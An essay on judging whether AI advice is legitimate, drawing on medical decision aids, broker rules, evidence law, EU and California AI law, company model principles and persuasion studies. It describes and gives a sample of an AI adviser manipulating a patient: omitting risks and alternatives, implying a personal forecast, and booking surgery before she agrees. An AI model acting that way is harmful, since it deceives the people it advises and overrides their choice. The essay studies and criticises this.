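To detect omissions, researchers need to know what the adviser could have said. A specialist can list the relevant facts in advance, and coders can then check which ones the adviser mentions. Suppose she lists 20 facts about a patient's operation, ten for surgery and ten against, and the adviser mentions ten of them. If it had picked them at random, all ten would favour surgery only about once in 185,000 times.

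Such a result would show that the adviser had selected its facts, but the reason might be innocent, for example if the patient had asked only about the benefits. Researchers could ask the adviser the same neutral question many times, with and without an instruction to increase bookings at the clinic. If the risks appeared in nine out of ten answers without the instruction and in two out of ten with it, that would be good evidence that the instruction caused the omission, even if every sentence in every answer was true.

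This works well when researchers control the adviser's instructions, but outsiders usually can't remove a company's instructions to see what changes. They can still compare the answers with the specialist's list, though that check will miss any fact she forgot to include.

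## Standards that legitimate advice has to meet

A specialist who lists the facts an adviser should have mentioned is applying a standard, even if it is unwritten. Doctors, brokers, judges, legislators and AI companies have written down their standards. Some are more binding than others, since a regulator can fine a broker for a misleading projection, while an AI company can rewrite its own principles whenever it likes. Most of these standards predate AI advisers or concern something narrower, but they have a lot in common.

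### Decision aids and public evidence

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that helps someone choose between treatments. Researchers and clinicians have been developing the International Patient Decision Aid Standards since 2003. Under the minimum criteria they published in 2014, a decision aid has to state the decision, describe the options with their benefits and harms, and explain what living with the results may be like. To earn certification, it must also show the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, cite its evidence, say how uncertain its probabilities are, and name whoever paid for it.

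Vivid presentation has a legitimate use in explaining what the results may be like, such as showing a patient what living with a numb leg involves. But the equal-detail criterion would rule out a decision aid that uses an animation to show recovery after surgery and only a paragraph to describe physiotherapy. The knee-replacement program tested in Texas has a milder form of this problem, since it gives a personal forecast only for surgery.

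In 2020 Blastland, Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed five rules for communicating evidence to the public. Communicators should inform people rather than persuade them, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people about misinformation they are likely to meet. Uncertainty and quality are easy to confuse. A large study of an operation can estimate its benefit within a narrow range and still be poor evidence, for example if the surgeons operated only on the fittest patients. An adviser that reported the range without mentioning how the patients were chosen would seem more careful than it was.

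### Simulations from a broker

American brokers work under stricter rules about forecasts. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, generally forbids them to predict or project an investment's performance when they communicate with the public. A notice from the SEC, the federal agency that oversees FINRA, describes two exceptions. Brokers may offer a calculator that works out what savings would come to at an assumed rate of return, because it does not predict how likely that rate is. Since 2004, they have also been allowed, under certain conditions, to offer investment analysis tools, which estimate the likelihood of different outcomes.

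Those conditions are now in Rule 2214. CertFuel's *Investment Analysis Tools*, a study guide for brokers' exams, lists the required disclosures. The broker must describe the tool's method, limitations and key assumptions, and explain that results may vary with each use. The broker must also say which investments the tool covers, whether it favours some of them and why, and that other investments may be as good or better. A fixed sentence, given in FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools*, must state that the projections are "hypothetical in nature" and "are not guarantees of future results".

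The disclosure about favoured investments is useful because it shows the investor which way the tool may be biased. The fixed sentence is less useful because brokers attach it to good and bad simulations alike. The list omits how often the tool's earlier forecasts came true, which would be the best evidence of its quality.

The general ban on projections may soon loosen. FINRA (2026) proposed to let brokers project performance or give a target return, under conditions meant to ensure that the figures are "carefully derived from a sound basis". According to *Unfinished Business* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, an earlier version from 2023 would have required brokers to disclose prominently that projected performance is hypothetical and not guaranteed. FINRA dropped this requirement because it thought that disclosing the projections' limitations would be enough. FINRA amended the proposal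 on June 30, and comments to the SEC were due by July 28, according to its bulletin (2026).

Putting less weight on the warning and more on the method seems sensible, provided somebody checks the method, which most investors could not do themselves.

### What an American jury may see

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. In Bayesian terms, evidence meets the first condition if its likelihood ratio is anything other than 1. Rule 403 then lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers, including unfair prejudice, "substantially" outweigh its value as proof, so the jury should still see evidence whose value and danger are about equal.

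The drafters' note to Rule 403, reproduced in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), defines unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly but not always an emotional one. Under this definition, evidence can upset jurors without being unfair. A photograph of a wound, for example, may show the direction of the blow. If nobody disputes the direction and the lawyer only wants to make the jury angry, the photograph proves little and the danger of unfair prejudice is greater.

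Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as diagrams and computer simulations, which a lawyer shows to help jurors understand the evidence but which are not evidence themselves. The judge weighs how much an aid helps against the danger that it will mislead. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* warns that an aid may distort or oversimplify the evidence, and that it "might appear to be substantive evidence of a disputed event". The judge can order changes to the aid, and the other side can ask the judge to explain its limited purpose to the jury. The aid normally stays out of the jury room, partly because jurors might give too much weight to the witness who used it.

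This is the legal counterpart of counting one study twice. If the animation of the woman on the hill only depicts the study's result, it is an illustrative aid. A spine model that its developers have tested on other patients could be evidence, but a lawyer would have to show that it was reliable. An AI adviser could easily make the same distinction by labelling each simulation as either an illustration of known evidence or a separate finding with its own record.

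The rule will probably be used often, since lawyers increasingly use aids, including computer simulations, to explain complex cases (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025, *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*). But the courtroom experiments give some reason to doubt that a judge's instruction can undo the effect of a persuasive animation.

### A draft rule for AI evidence

When an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires her to show that her methods are reliable. The rules leave a gap when nobody involved is an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime. The officer could not explain how the system reached that conclusion, and the defence could not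 cross-examine the system.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has proposed a Rule 707 to close the gap. Under its revised draft of May 2026, a party who offers AI output without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony by showing that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable use of those methods in the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain this to the judge, although other proof might be enough in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side fair notice.

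The draft note lists further matters for the judge to consider, including whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether the opposing side knows enough about how it works. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the output, but validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that objection. The judge should also consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

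These are good questions to ask about any AI adviser. The exception for unexplained systems is sensible because a long record of correct answers can be better evidence than an explanation. This is especially true when the system can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

But the rule is a long way from becoming law. Some commenters on the original draft thought it was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors were already using such evidence without experts. In May, the committee decided not to recommend action for now, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for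 Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

### AI law in Europe and California

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

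The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation. A system may appeal to both reason and emotion if it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate that information and choose freely.

Article 5 applies to systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour in this way, so an investigator does not always have to prove a harmful aim. The guidelines also state that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The law could therefore cover a system that learned to persuade in training but had no intentions, which several philosophical definitions would not count as manipulative.

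The harm threshold excludes a lot, however, so Article 5 is better understood as a ban on the worst cases than as a description of good advice. If an adviser uses false urgency to sell the back-surgery patient an overpriced cushion, she has probably not suffered significant harm. If it talks her into an operation she did not need, she may have, but she would still have to show that she would have decided differently without the manipulation.

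California has a much narrower law, in force since January 2026. It forbids makers of AI systems from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the system itself, that imply the advice comes from a licensed human health professional. Each use counts as a separate violation. Company lawyers can apply this law more easily than a general ban on manipulation because they can search for specific words, such as "doctor".

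The law may do little to reduce persuasion, since people in the experiments on source labels trusted an "AI nurse" no more than ChatGPT. But the law also protects the value of a real licence, because patients would learn very little from the title "nurse" if anything could use it.

### What AI companies ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should never steer users toward an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising only one side. It should take an objective point of view by default, and it should tell users about uncertainty that matters to their decisions.

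Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its model Claude should be calibrated, meaning no more or less confident than the evidence warrants, and should influence beliefs only by legitimate means. These include sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making sound arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution forbids even white lies, so an adviser that followed it could not tell a timid patient that her chance was 75% when it had calculated 46%.

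The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test works well on the adviser that cited a consensus to stop the patient asking about physiotherapy, because it would not want to tell her why it had brought up the consensus. The test works less well on honest overconfidence, because an adviser that has misread a study would be comfortable disclosing how it was persuading her.

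Publishing a principle does not ensure that a model follows it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing the constitution, yet the model still raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for them. Outsiders therefore need to test each model under the kind of instructions a business might give it.

### Seven shared criteria

From these standards it is possible to put together seven criteria for legitimate advice.

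The adviser's claims should be accurate and balanced, covering the serious alternatives and the harms as well as the benefits. A balanced summary can still favour one option. If nine good trials favour surgery and one poor trial favours physiotherapy, a fair summary will favour surgery. The adviser should also state how uncertain its figures are and how good the evidence is.

Appeals to emotion and expertise should be relevant to the decision. The rule on unfair prejudice, which concerns juries, and Anthropic's constitution, which concerns a chatbot, lead to nearly the same standard for appeals to emotion. California's law covers false credentials, and draft Rule 707 covers unsupported ones.

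The remaining criteria concern the person receiving the advice. She should know who gains if she follows it. She or somebody she trusts should be able to check the advice. And she should be free to refuse, ask more questions or wait.

None of the standards fully covers all seven criteria. Rule 2214, for example, is mainly about disclosure, so a broker could satisfy it with a simulation that had never predicted anything correctly. The criteria also differ in how easily an outsider can apply them. Anyone can tell from a transcript whether the adviser gave a range or named a source, but judging accuracy and balance requires knowledge of the subject.

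### The same recommendation, given twice

Suppose a clinic earns a fee for each back operation and provides an AI adviser to its patients. Dr Ward ran a trial of 400 people, half of whom had surgery and half physiotherapy. The patient's pain has lasted for over a year, and she has none of the warning signs that would make delay dangerous. The adviser could recommend surgery like this:

> In Dr Ward's trial, 55 in 100 people could walk without pain a year after surgery, compared with 40 in 100 after physiotherapy. The true difference could plausibly be from 5 to 25 people in 100. Surgery also injured a nerve in 2 of every 100, which can leave a leg numb for life. These animations show a typical good and bad result of each treatment, to illustrate the trial and not as extra evidence. Dr Ward recommends surgery for people who have been in pain for over a year, as you have. You told me that walking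 matters more to you than a small risk of numbness, so I would lean towards surgery. The clinic that provides this service earns a fee if you have the surgery. Here is the paper, which your own doctor can check. You can safely take a few months to decide.

Or like this:

> I have used your records to simulate your life a year after surgery. Here you are, walking up a hill. In the leading trial, 55 in 100 patients could walk without pain. Dr Ward, a world authority on the spine, recommends the operation. Her colleagues here are often fully booked, so I have reserved Thursday for you.

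Every sentence in the second message could be literally true. The adviser did use her records, but only to give the figure on the hill her height and hair colour.

| Criterion | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The figures match the trial | The figure is right, but "your records" suggests a personal forecast |
| Balance | Compares both treatments and mentions the injury | Leaves out physiotherapy and the injury |
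| Uncertainty | Gives a range | Gives none |
| Relevance | Shows typical results, and says whom Dr Ward's advice is for | Shows an unusual result, and offers her fame in place of her reasons |
| Interests | Discloses the fee | Does not mention it |
| Means to check | Provides the paper | Does not even name the trial |
| Freedom to refuse | Tells her she can wait | Books her in before she has agreed |

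Both messages recommend the same operation and support it with a simulation and Dr Ward's opinion. A rule against simulations or expert endorsements would remove useful parts of the first message. It would also not correct the second message's worst omission, which is that 40 in 100 people recover after physiotherapy.

The first message is more than twice as long, so a patient in a waiting room might stop reading after the second sentence. The adviser could reduce this risk by putting the comparison between the treatments first, as it does here, and by asking her afterwards to explain the choice in her own words. Doctors ask patients to do this to find out what they have understood.

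Some criteria matter more than others. Forgetting to give the range is a fault, but using her hair colour to make a forecast seem personal is closer to fraud. In an emergency, a good adviser might skip most of the criteria and tell her to call an ambulance.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

A critic could object that nobody can meet these criteria. Whoever presents the evidence has to mention one treatment first and describe either the 2 patients in 100 who suffer a nerve injury or the 98 who don't. These choices affect what people decide, so the first message also steers the patient, only in a more polite tone.

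Some presentations are fairer than others, even though the critic is right that none is neutral. The adviser can give both the 2 and the 98. It can put surgery first for half its patients and physiotherapy first for the rest, so the order does not consistently favour the clinic. Similarly, lawyers could show an animated collision from several positions, since a single camera angle can change whom viewers blame.

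Researchers can also measure which presentation informs people better. Suppose they randomly give patients one of two presentations of the same facts, and 60% choose surgery after the first but 45% after the second. The difference shows that presentation affected the choice, but not which version informed patients better. They could then ask patients to estimate the chances of recovery and injury. If the first group's answers are close to the trial's figures and the second group's are far off, the first presentation informs patients better, even though it is not neutral and leads to more operations.

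The objection is stronger when both groups know the figures equally well and still choose differently. Perhaps one group saw what living with a numb leg is like and the other only read about it. A test of knowledge can't determine how much that experience should count. The adviser can present the numb leg alongside an equally concrete picture of living with untreated pain, but someone still has to decide what counts as equally concrete.

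### Whether an adviser should recommend anything

If communicators should inform and not persuade, perhaps advisers should not make recommendations. Patient decision aids set out the options and help patients think about what matters to them, but generally don't recommend a choice, because the best one often depends on the patient's priorities.

There is a good argument for this restraint. People may adopt a recommendation without looking at the reasons, as Landes and colleagues found when an AI's advice moved participants although it had only restated the problem. A recommendation can also hide a value judgement inside what sounds like a medical finding. In Dr Ward's trial, surgery left 15 more people in 100 able to walk without pain, and injured a nerve in 2. If nothing else differed between the treatments, surgery would be the better choice for anyone who thinks that

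harm of a nerve injury < (15/2) × benefit of walking without pain

or, in other words, that the injury is less than 7.5 times as bad as pain-free walking is good. No trial can tell the patient whether she thinks so.

But refusing to recommend also has drawbacks. Many patients ask a doctor what she would do because they cannot easily combine a dozen facts themselves. A good doctor's recommendation is also evidence, because it may reflect experience that she cannot fully put into words. And an adviser that states no opinion can still steer people through its choice of facts, while an open recommendation at least gives them something to disagree with.

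A conditional recommendation keeps most of the benefits of both approaches. The adviser can recommend surgery if the patient would accept a small risk of numbness for a better chance of walking without pain, and physiotherapy if she would not. The adviser can also tell her how firm that recommendation is. If the true difference between the treatments were only 5 in 100, the threshold would fall from 7.5 to 2.5, so the decision is closer than the headline figures suggest for someone who considers the injury five times as bad.

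A rule against persuasion seems better suited to a statistics office, which addresses millions of people with different priorities, than to an adviser, which can ask one person about hers. The adviser must still base its recommendation on her answers and not on the clinic's fee.

### The argument that disclosure is enough

Most of these standards require some disclosure, though disclosure alone is probably not enough to make advice legitimate. It helps because people routinely correct for influences they know about. A shopper who hears a salesman praise a sofa knows that he would probably have praised any sofa, and gives the praise little weight. If an adviser tells the patient that it is an AI, that the clinic earns a fee and that the animation is only an illustration, she may be able to discount its advice in the same way. Disclosure also leaves the decision to her, and regulators don't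 have to rule on every claim.

To correct for an influence, she needs to know roughly how large it is, as well as that it exists. Suppose the adviser that raised her confidence from 30% to 86% with ten true facts then discloses that it chose only favourable ones. If there are ten equally strong facts on the other side, she should return to 30%. If there are only two, she should settle at about 78%. She learns from the disclosure that facts are missing, but she can't tell how far to lower her confidence without knowing what they are.

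She may also not react to the disclosure. Investors who knew that a bank had an interest in their choice followed its chatbot as readily as others followed a neutral one. Knowing only that a machine wrote the advice also seems to offer little protection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence.

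### A warning before the conversation

A more specific warning does seem to help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was a short paragraph saying that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

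Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The AI argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants in the second experiment learned which side the AI had been instructed to argue for.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), a large effect for a paragraph of text. Also telling people which way the AI would push them made no significant difference beyond the general warning. This is surprising if people protect themselves by working out which way to correct their views, but they could probably tell the AI's direction from the conversation anyway.

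But "about half" is a rough figure. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. Both figures depend on how the researchers combined two fairly different experiments. The 8.4 points may also include some movement that the AI did not cause, because people who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the persuasion.

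The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly targeted. But every AI in the experiments was trying to persuade, so nobody could find out what the warning would do to honest advice. That matters because a uniform discount would help in one case and harm in the other. Suppose a warning halved every change in the patient's belief:

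| | Without a warning | With a warning | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten favourable facts, ten unfavourable ones withheld | 86% | 58% | 30% |
| One study, fairly presented | 46% | 38% | 46% |

She would still be 28 points too confident with the one-sided adviser, and would now be 8 points too doubtful with the honest one. Orchinik and Rand point out that their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so medical advice may work differently from political argument. A study could test this by giving the same warning before good and bad advice on questions with known answers.

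### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Fan and colleagues tried to teach people how AI works with a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the response that would earn more reward. Along the way, they see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

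In the trial, 274 Americans either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then dealt with one of three agents built on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain choices. No real money changed hands.

The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If 50 in 100 people would have been persuaded without it, about 37 would have been persuaded with it, though the data are compatible with anything from 26 to 49. It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but their scores did not predict whether an agent persuaded them.

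The tutorial also did not clearly help people distinguish good requests from bad ones. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for the children's charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this but see some encouraging signs. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity ($72 compared with $62) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 compared with $61). These averages are weak evidence because they leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have affected who refused.

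Fan and colleagues are also encouraged that people who had taken the tutorial on how AI persuades rated the hotel agent as more truthful, at 6.2 out of 7 compared with 5.3. The researchers had classed this agent as ethical, but by their own count, 23% of its sentences presented information in a biased way and 15% used scarcity to press for a decision. Participants could have judged the agent more accurately with a full list of the available hotels, including the ones it had not promoted.
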